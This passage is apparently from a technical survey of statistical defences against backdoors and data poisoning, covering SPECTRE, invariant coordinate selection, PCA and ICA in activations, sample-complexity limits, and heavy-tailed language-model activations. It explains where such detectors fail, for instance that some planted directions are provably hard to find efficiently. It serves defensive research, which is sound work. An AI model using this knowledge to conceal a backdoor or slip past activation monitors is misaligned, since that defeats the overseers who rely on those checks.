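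In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) applied the same idea to language model activations. They trained models to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained other names. The trusted set held easy questions with correct answers, and the detector had to identify the faulty mode on harder questions. The quantum entropy score had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, the next best method that also used the unlabelled test data reached 0.828.

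Anomalies did not have to be rare in this experiment, because the covariance came only from trusted samples. But whitening with a trusted covariance exposes any difference between the trusted and test data, including harmless differences between easy and hard questions. No detector that Johnston and colleagues tried worked on every model and task.

### Invariant coordinate selection

SPECTRE whitens with one covariance-like matrix and then looks for directions that have unusual variance according to another. **Invariant coordinate selection** (ICS) is the general form of this comparison. It takes two scatter matrices, V₁ and V₂, which measure spread in different ways but respond to rescaling and rotation of the data just as the covariance matrix does. It then finds the directions b that satisfy

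V₂b = λV₁b

These are the joint eigenvectors of the two matrices. The eigenvalue λ is the spread along b according to V₂, divided by the spread according to V₁. Computing the eigenvectors is equivalent to whitening with V₁ and then running PCA with V₂. The next table shows the results of several combinations on the invented data, including plain PCA, which is not a form of ICS because it does not whiten.

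| Whiten with | Measure spread with | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain PCA) | Covariance | 4 | 2.71 |
| Covariance | Covariance | 1 | 1 |
| Clean covariance | Covariance | 1 | 2.71 |
| Covariance | Fourth-moment matrix | 1 | 2.5 |

*Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace* (2024) explains that all scatter matrices are proportional to one another if the data are elliptical, meaning that their contours are ellipsoids, as in a Gaussian. The eigenvalues from the comparison are then all equal, and no direction stands out. Outliers and clusters break the proportionality, though clean activations with an irregular distribution can too.

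The word "invariant" means that ICS returns the same coordinates, apart from their signs, after any invertible linear change of the data, such as a change of units. Plain PCA lacks this property. Halving every horizontal coordinate in the invented data would reduce the horizontal variance from 4 to 1, and PCA would then rank the vertical axis first. Invariance suits activations because the next layer can undo such a change, so the original scale of a neuron means little.

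The usual pair is the covariance matrix and the fourth-moment matrix, which were used earlier to count non-Gaussian directions. Archimbaud, Drmač and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Considerations and a New Implementation for ICS*, identify this pair with an ICA method called fourth-order blind identification. This method needs only two eigenvalue calculations, so unlike FastICA, it can't get stuck at a poor starting point. But it distinguishes sources by their kurtosis, so if two have the same kurtosis, it finds the plane that contains them without separating them. Mondon, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *ICS for Complex Data with Application to Outlier Detection for Density Data*, add that ICS, unlike ICA, doesn't assume a model of independent sources.

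Archimbaud and colleagues recommend the covariance and fourth-moment pair in their quality-control study when outliers make up no more than about 2% of the data. The invented data show why the pair suits rare outliers. When the anomalous share falls from 5% to 1%, the variance added by the shift drops from 1.71 to 0.36, but the excess kurtosis rises slightly, from 6.0 to 6.6. This advantage shrinks in higher dimensions, because the same kurtosis moves the fourth-moment eigenvalue less from 1. With 60 dimensions and 1% anomalies, that eigenvalue is about 1.11, while whitening with the true clean covariance would still give an eigenvalue of 1.36.

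The study also tested a pair of matrices that resembles SPECTRE's. The data were whitened with a robust estimate, the covariance of the most compact 75% of the samples, and spread was measured with the ordinary covariance. In the 25-dimensional simulations with 2% outliers, this pair detected 93.4% of the outliers and flagged 1.0% of the clean samples, compared with 91.4% and 0.6% for the recommended pair. Using two robust matrices detected only 45% of the outliers in six dimensions, because the outliers must affect one of the matrices to create a detectable difference between them.

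In a test on real data, the recommended pair flagged fewer good parts when it kept fewer directions. A manufacturer had measured 88 electronic properties of 902 parts and sold them all, and customers returned two as defective. The pair ranked both defective parts above all the others on its first direction. With three directions, chosen from a plot of the eigenvalues, it flagged both defective parts and five good ones. Automatic selection rules kept 14 or 50 directions and flagged 39 or 87 good parts, probably because the good parts' measurements were not Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses all 88 directions, flagged both defective parts and 119 good ones. PCA flagged at least 21 good parts however many components it kept.

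Another industrial data set contained a measurement that was identical for 497 of 520 units, much like a neuron that outputs zero for nearly every input. The robust estimate could not be computed, and dropping the measurement would have hidden both known outliers. The covariance and fourth-moment pair detected both outliers with one false alarm.

Whitening becomes unstable when some direction has almost no variance, because it divides by a number close to zero and magnifies rounding errors. The 2022 implementation reduces these errors by factorising the data directly instead of inverting the covariance matrix. *Generalized implementation of invariant coordinate selection with positive semi-definite scatter matrices* (2024) extends ICS to matrices with no variance in some directions. Both still need enough data. Mondon and colleagues note that ICS fails when there are more dimensions than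 samples, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, only 904 more than the 4,096 activation coordinates.

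## How many components and how many samples

A covariance matrix estimated from little more than one sample per coordinate may be invertible but is far from accurate. Most defences therefore first project the activations onto a smaller number k of principal components, and whether they find the poisoned samples can depend on k.

### Choosing k

If k is too small, the projection drops the direction that separates the groups. If k is too large, it includes directions that the defender can't estimate well from the available samples. Hayase and colleagues attribute part of the second problem to heavy tails. Along low-variance directions, clean activations may have more extreme values than a Gaussian would, and these cause errors in a robust estimator designed for Gaussian data.

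No fixed number of principal components, k, worked in all the SPECTRE experiments. Against 500 label-consistent poisoned images made with a generative network, SPECTRE worked only with k at most 55, and it failed completely at k = 60. Against 31 poisoned images with a two-pixel trigger, it worked only with k at least 85. Thirty-one images add very little variance, so the direction that separates them ranks low among the principal components.

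The table shows the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed, on average and in the worst of the attacks.

| Choice of k | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k for each attack, known only in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

SPECTRE chooses k automatically with the same test it uses to find the target class, but compares values of k instead of classes. For each k up to some maximum, it temporarily removes the suspicious samples, whitens all the samples with the covariance of the remaining ones, and averages the quantum entropy score. It then keeps the k with the highest average. This score is a weighted average of the variances in the whitened data, so it rises if the removed samples were poisoned.

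In a 1,000-sample version of the invented data set, SPECTRE would remove 75 samples. With k = 1, PCA keeps only the horizontal axis, nearly all the removed samples are clean, and the average score is about 1.5. With k = 2, SPECTRE removes the anomalies and the average is about 3.2, so the rule correctly selects k = 2. The average exceeds 1 even at k = 1 because removing the most extreme samples always shrinks the estimated variance. A defender can therefore use the average to compare choices of k, but an average above 1 is not evidence of poisoning.

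The number of components can also make little difference. In the attack with 31 images, the average score stayed between roughly 1.2 and 1.6 for every k that Hayase and colleagues plotted. Activation clustering gave similar results with six, ten and fourteen components, but those attacks used far more poison.

### When a shift stands out from the noise

Suppose there are no anomalies, and the clean activations are d-dimensional Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is then σ², but the eigenvalues computed from n samples spread out around that value. Random matrix theory shows that when d and n are both large, they fill the range from σ²(1 − √(d/n))² to σ²(1 + √(d/n))². For d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, this is 0.009σ² to 3.6σ², so the sample variance along the first principal component is 3.6 times the true variance, even though the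 data contain only noise.

A shifted minority adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, which has to compete with this spread. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the outcome with the BBP phase transition, which takes its name from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The shift produces a separate top eigenvalue only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² / σ² > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the first principal component of the sample becomes perpendicular to the true direction as d and n grow, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024). If the data are Gaussian and the direction is completely random, no other method can find it either. The second result doesn't rule out ICA for two shifted groups, because their mixture is not Gaussian.

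In a class of 5,000 samples with 125 poisoned, ε is 2.5% and ε(1 − ε) is 0.0244. With d = 4,096, √(d/n) is 0.905, so ‖Δ‖² must exceed 0.905/0.0244 ≈ 37 times σ², a shift of about 6.1σ. With d = 50, √(d/n) is 0.1, and a shift of about 2.0σ is enough.

Even above the threshold, PCA finds Δ only approximately. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the angle between the true and estimated directions in Gaussian data. The table applies this formula to the same class. The gap is the distance between the two groups when the defender projects new samples onto the estimated direction.

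| Shift | Angle, d = 4,096 | Gap | Angle, d = 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 90° | 0 | 29° | 2.6σ |
| 5σ | 90° | 0 | 12° | 4.9σ |
| 7σ | 60° | 3.5σ | 7° | 6.9σ |
| 10σ | 37° | 8.0σ | 4° | 10.0σ |

These figures apply in the limit of large d and n. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that there is no sharp threshold for fixed d and n. The probability of losing the direction instead rises gradually.

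The columns for d = 50 also hold only if the reduction from 4,096 to 50 dimensions keeps the whole shift. Fifty random directions would keep only 50/4,096, or 1.2%, of its squared length on average, shrinking a 5σ shift to about 0.55σ. PCA can do much better on real activations because their variance is concentrated in relatively few directions, and the shift may lie partly among those. This concentration also makes the threshold only a rough guide. The noise along 4,000 nearly constant directions matters less than the formula implies, but a clean direction with large variance can still rank above the shift, no matter how many samples there are.

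### What a robust covariance estimate costs

The guarantee for SPECTRE's covariance estimate requires roughly d²/ε² samples in d dimensions. At ε = 2.5%, that is 4 million samples for 50 dimensions and 27 billion for 4,096. SPECTRE worked with about 5,000 samples, so detection must need far fewer than the guarantee requires.

The guarantee limits the combined error of all d² entries of the covariance matrix to roughly ε. Even without corruption, each entry of a whitened covariance matrix has a sampling error of about 1/√n. These errors combine to about d/√n, so reducing the total to ε takes d²/ε² samples. Rarer poison requires more samples because ε is smaller.

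A defender might accept variances correct to within a factor of two. Order d samples contain enough information for this, but *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) shows that efficient algorithms need nearly d² if they use the data only through averages. Checking a covariance matrix takes no fewer samples than estimating it. *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that testing whether Gaussian data have a given covariance takes order d samples if all of them are clean, but order d² if even a small constant fraction is corrupt.

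If d dimensions require d² samples, 5,000 samples are enough for about 70 dimensions. This is between the 55 and 85 dimensions that SPECTRE needed in the two attacks above, but the theory leaves out constant factors, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Rare poison is easier to handle when the accuracy target stays fixed. The estimator in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) needs a number of samples only slightly more than proportional to d, provided that ε is well below 1/√d. That bound is 14% for 50 dimensions and 1.6% for 4,096, so a poison fraction of 2.5% meets the condition only in 50 dimensions. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) addresses the related problem of estimating the mean in units of the clean spread. Its efficient algorithm needs roughly ε²d² samples when this exceeds d, which is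 about 10,500 for 4,096 dimensions and ε = 2.5%, or twice the size of a CIFAR-10 class. These results suggest that using all 4,096 dimensions is less hopeless than the figure of 27 billion implies, but Hayase and colleagues used neither algorithm.

### How ICA overfits

In high dimensions, some directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and ICA may return one of them.

The problem is worst when d is at least n − 1. The defender could then choose almost any n projections that average zero and solve linear equations for a direction that produces them. One sample could be far out and all the others at the same value, like the earlier example of nine zeros and a 10. With 5,000 samples, the excess kurtosis of such a list is about 4,995. A plot of two components can be equally misleading. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a proof by Pires and Branco that, when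 d is at least n − 1, every two-dimensional picture of the points has a pair of directions that reproduces it, up to stretching and slanting.

ICA can isolate a single sample long before d reaches n. After whitening with the sample covariance, the squared distances from the mean average exactly d, so in Gaussian noise almost every sample lies about √d from the mean. A sample's projection onto the direction pointing at it is therefore about √d, which adds about d²/n to the average fourth power of the projections in that direction. With 5,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise, this gives the following values.

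| Dimensions | Projection of the chosen sample | Excess kurtosis in its direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 199 |
| 4,096 | 64 | about 3,350 |

A group of 125 anomalous samples at a distance of 6 standard deviations produces an excess kurtosis of 7.7 along the attack direction. With 200 dimensions, the direction of an ordinary clean sample scores slightly higher, and there are thousands of clean samples to choose from. The log-cosh contrast gives less weight to extreme values, so by the same calculation a single clean sample overtakes the group only at about 1,100 dimensions. Both dimension counts are optimistic, because a search over all directions may find one that is even less Gaussian.

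In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) use synthetic data and magnetic recordings of the brain to show that ICA produces spurious signals consisting of a spike when there are too few samples or too much noise. They also describe a second kind of overlearning, in which slow fluctuations produce bumps instead of spikes. This second kind depends on the order of the samples, so it could affect the successive tokens of a text but not a shuffled set of photographs.

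Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, showed that what a search can find in Gaussian data without any structure depends on the ratio d/n as both d and n grow.

- If d/n grows without limit, some projection of the data approximates any distribution at all.
- If d/n approaches a positive number, some non-Gaussian distributions are possible and others are not.
- If d/n approaches zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

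The third result is compatible with the table, even though 200 dimensions and 5,000 samples give a high kurtosis there with d/n at only 0.04. All but one of the 5,000 projections follow a Gaussian closely. The one exception hardly changes the distribution, but it dominates the kurtosis because kurtosis depends on fourth powers. To prevent a single sample from having this effect, n has to be much larger than d², not just much larger than d.

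A search can also find clusters in noise. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved that when the number of samples n is even and there are at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction projects half the samples onto one value and half onto another. The projection's excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible. With fewer noise dimensions, the lowest excess kurtosis among all directions is higher, but it tends to fall as the number of dimensions grows. A defender who used ICA followed by two-means could mistake such a split for a sign that the class is heavily poisoned.

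An algorithm may not find a misleading direction even if one exists. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, worked out exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can produce from Gaussian noise when n/d is fixed. A projection outside that set suggests real structure in the data. Their description requires solving a stochastic control problem, so simulation is a simpler way for a defender to see which distributions can come from noise.

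### Checks on a suspicious direction

The defender can repeat the whole procedure on artificial Gaussian data with the same n and d. If the contrast is no larger on the real data than on the artificial data, the component is uninformative. The test by Radojicic and Nordhausen is a more careful version of this comparison. It estimates how many directions are non-Gaussian, which can help the defender choose k for ICA.

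Another check is to split the samples at random into two halves of 2,500, fit the transform on one half, and measure the excess kurtosis of the other half along the same direction. If ICA found the direction by chance in Gaussian noise, the kurtosis in the other half should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.1. For the genuine group of 125 anomalous samples, about 62 fall in each half, so the kurtosis should stay near 7.7. It also helps to fit both halves separately and compare the directions, because two unrelated directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

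Deleting the most extreme sample and recomputing the kurtosis takes even less computation. If the kurtosis drops sharply, the component described only that sample. This doesn't prove that the sample is harmless, because a component can fail both this check and the split-data check whether it isolates a single attacked input or an ordinary one.

Splitting the data can expose a bad direction but does not help find a good one. Grozavescu and Girolami showed this by adding pure noise coordinates to data with a hidden pair of groups. An unrestricted search on the first part of the data moved towards the noise. With 800 samples in the second part, a false direction could still score higher than the true one. With 12,800, the true direction scored higher, but the search had never found it. SPECTRE's results did not improve when Hayase and colleagues computed the principal components for each half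 of the activations from the other half.

Grozavescu and Girolami removed false signals by searching fewer dimensions. They knew from the physics of the measurement which directions could contain a signal, and discarded the rest. A defender has no such knowledge about a backdoor. Bickel and colleagues instead restrict each projection to a few coordinates. Under this restriction, all projections of structureless Gaussian data look Gaussian as d and n grow. This could help detect a trigger that activates a few particular neurons, as the road-sign sticker did, but would miss one whose effect spreads over the whole layer.

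### How many samples FastICA needs

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that FastICA, run from a random start, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to recover a genuine non-Gaussian direction in its first step. A rough calculation with the kurtosis version shows why.

- A random starting direction has a coordinate of about 1/√d along the hidden direction.
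- The update cubes this coordinate and multiplies it by the excess kurtosis κ, which gives κ/d^1.5.
- Each of the d coordinates also picks up a sampling error of about 1/√n, or √(d/n) in total.
- The hidden direction dominates only if κ/d^1.5 exceeds √(d/n), so n must exceed about d⁴/κ².

Their experiments used whitened Gaussian noise with two equal groups hidden along one direction. With d² samples, FastICA's estimate stayed about as far from the hidden direction as a random guess. With slightly more than d³, the estimate improved slowly and unevenly. With d⁴, FastICA found the direction in a few steps. Using the same samples at every step instead of drawing new ones gave similar results.

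Better algorithms need fewer samples. Ricci and colleagues cite Auddy and Yuan's result that order d samples are enough with unlimited computing power, while efficient algorithms need order d². FastICA can achieve order d² with a special choice of starting point. The next table compares these requirements without constants.

| Task | Order of samples | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
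| Non-Gaussian direction, unlimited computing | d | 10 | 50 | 4,096 |
| Non-Gaussian direction, best efficient methods | d² | 100 | 2,500 | 17 million |
| Non-Gaussian direction, FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 10,000 | 6 million | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Robust covariance with the full guarantee, ε = 2.5% | d²/ε² | 160,000 | 4 million | 27 billion |

FastICA can therefore reliably search at most about ten dimensions from a random start when a class has 5,000 samples. Activation clustering uses ten components, although its clusters don't depend on whether the search succeeds. Strongly non-Gaussian data require fewer samples, as the κ² in the calculation suggests. On small patches of ImageNet photographs, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² samples.

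Weak shifts are especially hard to find with ICA. For a small shift, the added variance is proportional to the square of the shift's length, and the excess kurtosis is proportional to the fourth power. The PCA threshold implies that halving the shift's length requires 16 times as many samples. In Grozavescu and Girolami's analysis, a kurtosis search needs up to 256 times as many, though their bound is sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer may be enough.

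PCA and the kurtosis search were also compared in simulations, with the kurtosis search given the advantage of knowing which few dimensions contained the signal. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, the kurtosis search found the separating direction at less than half the signal strength that PCA needed. PCA had a similar advantage, again needing less than half the signal strength, with 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples. The point at which PCA became better varied by more than a factor of 100 with the settings, so the comparison does not give a defender a fixed rule for choosing between them. It also assumes that no clean direction has more variance than the separating one, which is often false for activations.

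### Directions that are hard to find efficiently

Some hidden directions are hard to find because of the computing time required. Theorists study them with a simple form of non-Gaussian component analysis, in which the data follow a known distribution A along one unknown direction v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The task is to find v.

The difficulty depends on the moments of A, which are the averages of its powers. Suppose the first m moments equal those of a standard Gaussian and the next one does not. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, explain that calculating moment m + 1 directly finds v with about d^(m+1) samples. With unlimited computing time, on the order of d samples are usually enough, unless A is too close to a Gaussian. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a precise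 limit, at which a measure of the distance between the two distributions is about d/(8n).

In a standard hard example, the data form thin parallel layers stacked along a hidden direction v. The layers' positions and weights are chosen so that many moments along v match a Gaussian's. Anyone who knew v could see the layers in a histogram of the data projected onto it, but projections onto most other directions are very close to Gaussian.

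The main evidence that such directions are hard to find comes from **statistical query lower bounds**. A statistical query algorithm specifies a bounded function and receives the function's average over the distribution, with a small error, but never sees individual samples. Reducing this error to τ takes about 1/τ² samples. PCA, moment calculations and gradient descent can all work this way.

A random direction v is almost perpendicular to any direction the algorithm might test, with a cosine of about 1/√d. So if the first m moments match, the average of a function along the tested direction differs from its Gaussian value by at most order (1/√d)^(m+1). Measuring such a small difference takes about d^(m+1) samples. Queries that combine many directions can need fewer samples, but the lower bound covers them too. An algorithm must use either a number of samples that grows as a power of d,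 with an exponent proportional to m, or exponential time.

The original proof also required a certain distance between A and the Gaussian to be finite. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) later removed that condition. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves a similar limit for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family based on convex optimisation. Under mild conditions, these algorithms fail with fewer than about d^((m+1)/2) samples. None of these theorems covers every possible algorithm, but if the problem is as hard as they suggest, no efficient test of activation statistics is guaranteed to find every planted backdoor.

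Lattice methods are an exception to the pattern. They work when A takes only a few exact values, such as whole numbers, even if many of its moments match a Gaussian's. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy a linear equation c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0. Projecting both sides onto v gives the same equation for the projections, which are unknown whole numbers. The LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), can recover these numbers from the coefficients. Linear algebra then gives v, up to sign. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) shows that d + 1 samples are enough in a case where sum-of-squares algorithms fail.

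This doesn't contradict the statistical query bounds, because the method uses exact relations between individual samples, which averages do not reveal. Diakonikolas and Kane's 2021 version works only if errors are at most exponentially small in d, and pancakes of ordinary thickness remain hard. In 4,096 dimensions, the rounding error of 32-bit numbers would be far too large. There is also no reason to expect activations to take whole-number values along a hidden direction.

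A plain mean shift is one of the easier cases because its low moments differ from a Gaussian's. After whitening with the clean covariance, the defender can detect the shift in the second moment, and PCA can find a shift of fixed size with a number of samples proportional to d. Whitening with all the samples removes this difference, so the defender has to use the third moment or, if the groups are equal in size, the fourth. The sum-of-squares bound then rises to about d^1.5 samples for the third moment and d² for the fourth, which are both still feasible when d is moderate. Goyal and Shetty proved that their entropy method needs only polynomial time and samples, provided that every non-Gaussian direction has a low-order moment sufficiently different from a Gaussian's and the data have no heavy tails.

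## Heavy tails and ordinary features in language model activations

Most of the calculations so far assume that clean activations are roughly Gaussian, but in language models they are not. The activations of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) contain values thousands of times larger than usual, and these can dominate both the covariance matrix and the kurtosis. Many ordinary features are also as non-Gaussian as a backdoor would be.

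### Extreme tokens and coordinates

For a short sentence, a middle layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that at most four are extreme. The largest averages about 2,560, while the median size is 0.2. The extreme values always occur in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, and in some other models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

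These values are part of normal processing. They hardly depend on the text, and the model works poorly without them. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages made no difference. The values are real outliers, but a detector that flags the first token of every text because of them has not found an anomaly.

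By a rough calculation, these tokens can account for nearly all of the variance. Suppose every text has 128 tokens, the first token has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, and all other values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The first tokens are a shifted minority with ε = 1/128, so they add ε(1 − ε) × 2,500², or about 48,000, to the variance. The ordinary variance across all 4,096 coordinates totals only about 1,000, so one direction accounts for 98% of the total variance. An anomalous 1% of tokens would have to be shifted by about 2,200 to add as much variance, which is 70 times the typical distance of an ordinary token from the mean.

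Real models behave much like this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%.

Filtering by length is more general. For Qwen models, Delisle and Tan tried removing activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations, so few can have been between 5 and 20 times the median length. Their results and formula imply that the first component's share fell from about 99% to about 3%. However, the filter would also remove an anomaly that makes activations very long, so a defender could miss it.

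Variance is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a direction. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), two of GPT-2's 768 directions account for 90% of the variance after an early layer. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well, rose from 47 to 3,441 when the middle layers kept only the top eight directions, with about 95% of the variance. It rose to 145 when they kept 256 directions, with about 99.9%. A defender who keeps enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance could therefore discard much of the information the model relies on, and perhaps the trace of a trigger too.

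Whitening removes the excess variance but not the excess kurtosis. In the 128-token example, the excess kurtosis along the extreme coordinate is about 123, compared with 6.0 for the shifted minority in the invented data set. ICA would therefore find the first tokens before it found an attack of that kind.

### Scaling activations to unit length

Differences in length can also create heavy tails in every direction. Suppose activations are Gaussian, and then a random half of them are doubled in length. The squared scaling factor is 1 or 4, with mean 2.5 and variance 2.25, so the excess kurtosis is 3 × 2.25/2.5² = 1.08 along every direction, although no direction is special.

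Dividing each activation by its own length removes this effect and limits the influence of extreme tokens on the covariance. In the 128-token example, the first token becomes a vector of length one along its extreme coordinate, and its share of the total variance falls from 98% to less than 1%. But ordinary tokens now have values of only about 1/64 in each coordinate, so first tokens still stand out along the extreme coordinate. The excess kurtosis there is still about 116, so ICA will probably still give them a component.

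The scaling also discards each activation's length. Of the four clean samples used earlier, (8, 8) and (2, 2) both become (0.71, 0.71), and an anomalous activation at (80, 80) would too. If an attack changes only an activation's length, no later step can detect it unless the defender records the lengths separately.

### Fitting ICA to a language model

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, used unit-length scaling to make ICA work on language models. They looked for readable directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million token activations from each layer. Their procedure for each layer has four steps.

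1. Scale every activation to length one.
2. Centre and whiten the activations, then run FastICA with the log-cosh contrast. At first, ask for as many components as there are coordinates, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small.
3. Accept the fit if every component has almost stopped changing from one round to the next. If some are still changing when the rounds run out, accept it anyway if 95% have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
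4. If the fit fails this test too, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with one million activations.

| | All components must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 2 | 6 |
| Unit length | 8 | 10 |

The two changes together raised the number from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of FastICA rounds by 21.5%.

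ICA can converge to an incorrect fit. With unit-length scaling and only 1,000 activations, nine layers passed the strict test, one more than with a million. But 1,000 samples in 768 dimensions are so few that ICA can find extreme directions in pure noise. FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction in small image patches with on the order of d² samples, where d is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, d² is about 590,000. A million samples exceeds that but is far below the d⁴ that the theory requires in the worst case. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even d² would be 5.3 million.

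The other two shortcuts suit exploration better than detection. The 95% rule can leave 38 of GPT-2's 768 components unsettled, and one of them might be the direction of a small poisoned group. Halving the number of components makes the whitening step drop the directions with the least variance, which is where Hayase and colleagues often found the poison in image models.

### Ordinary features look like triggers

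Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the same scaled activations along three kinds of direction. The activations were close to Gaussian along random directions. Kurtosis was higher along directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. It was highest along ICA directions in all three models, as expected, because ICA searches for directions with high kurtosis.

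Annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model to find out what each one responds to. They labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and could not explain the other 8. They tested labels on matched sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "After" scored −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 when "through" replaced that word. A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6.

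The sample also gives a base rate for non-Gaussian features. Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of every sampled component. The median is about 20, and about 130 of the 150 components exceed the 6.0 of the invented data set. By the formula for two Gaussian groups, a 5% minority can never have an excess kurtosis above about 15, however far away it is. **The typical ordinary component is therefore more non-Gaussian than any 5% attack of this simple kind could be.**

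A word detector and a trigger detector have the same statistical form because both respond strongly to a small share of tokens and weakly to the rest. If a feature is fully active on one token in 300 and zero elsewhere, its excess kurtosis is about 295. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298, the highest in the sample. Other components respond to Turkish text, non-breaking spaces, references to a spokesperson, or one particular string in a code snippet. Without reading the labels, a defender could easily mistake any of these for a planted trigger.

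Low kurtosis is more useful as a sign that ICA has failed to find a feature. Six of the eight components that the annotators could not explain had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, so they may be little more than noise.

Kurtosis also varies with how much context a feature needs. Liu and Han shortened the text before a token and measured how many tokens were enough to restore a component's response. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. If backdoors follow the same pattern, a trigger of one rare word would produce higher kurtosis than one that depends on the topic of a whole passage, but more ordinary word detectors would have similarly high kurtosis.

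ICA components were more useful than principal components for recognising known concepts. Liu and Han tested this with sparse probing. For eight classification data sets, they chose the few components whose averages differed most between categories and trained a linear classifier on only those. ICA gave consistently higher accuracy than PCA in all three models, though Liu and Han plot the accuracies rather than list them. Choosing the components required category labels, which a defender does not have for an unknown attack.

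Liu and Han studied interpretability, so they did not plant backdoors or measure how well any component separates attacked inputs from clean ones. Their results make it plausible that a trigger would get its own component, but a defender would still have to recognise that component among hundreds of ordinary ones in each layer.

The problem also arises with images. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, also an interpretability study, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied FastICA to three models that process both images and text. They extracted 740 components per layer from the activations of image tokens, each of which represents a small region of a picture, although some layers did not converge. Some components responded to zebras or broccoli, others to black regions, and others to a particular part of the picture, such as the upper left. A defender looking for a sticker that always appears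 in one corner should therefore expect clean models to have components for that corner too.

### How outliers distort ICA

Outliers can mislead ICA at two stages. They distort the covariance matrix used for whitening, and they can rotate the estimated directions during the search. Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues (2025) note in *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation* that FastICA has an unbounded influence function whatever its contrast, even log-cosh, so the effect of one sample has no limit as the sample moves farther away.

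Their robust method, RICA, changes both stages. It whitens with the minimum covariance determinant, a robust covariance estimate based on the most compact part of the data, which by default tolerates up to 25% outliers. It then looks for independence directly, using distance correlation, instead of searching for non-Gaussian directions. Distance correlation compares how far apart pairs of samples are in one set of coordinates with how far apart they are in another, and it is zero only if the two sets are independent. RICA finds the component with the smallest distance correlation to everything else, removes it, and repeats the search in the remaining space.

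Ordinary distance correlation is still sensitive to large numbers of outliers, so RICA transforms the data before measuring it. The "bowl transform" multiplies each point x by

10u²(1 − u)², with u = tanh(‖x‖/q)

where q is a constant that depends on the dimension, about 3.02 for a single coordinate. With this constant, the values 1, 3 and 10 become about 0.47, 1.01 and 0.0007. Moderate values keep their influence, while a far outlier ends up close to zero. An extra coordinate ensures that no two points land in the same place, so a distance correlation of zero still implies independence.

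Leyder and colleagues tested RICA on mixtures of 18 kinds of source. They measured the Amari error, which is 0 for perfect separation and typically about 0.4 for a random guess. In the contaminated data, they replaced 10% of the samples with either a tight, distant group or extreme values scattered on both sides.

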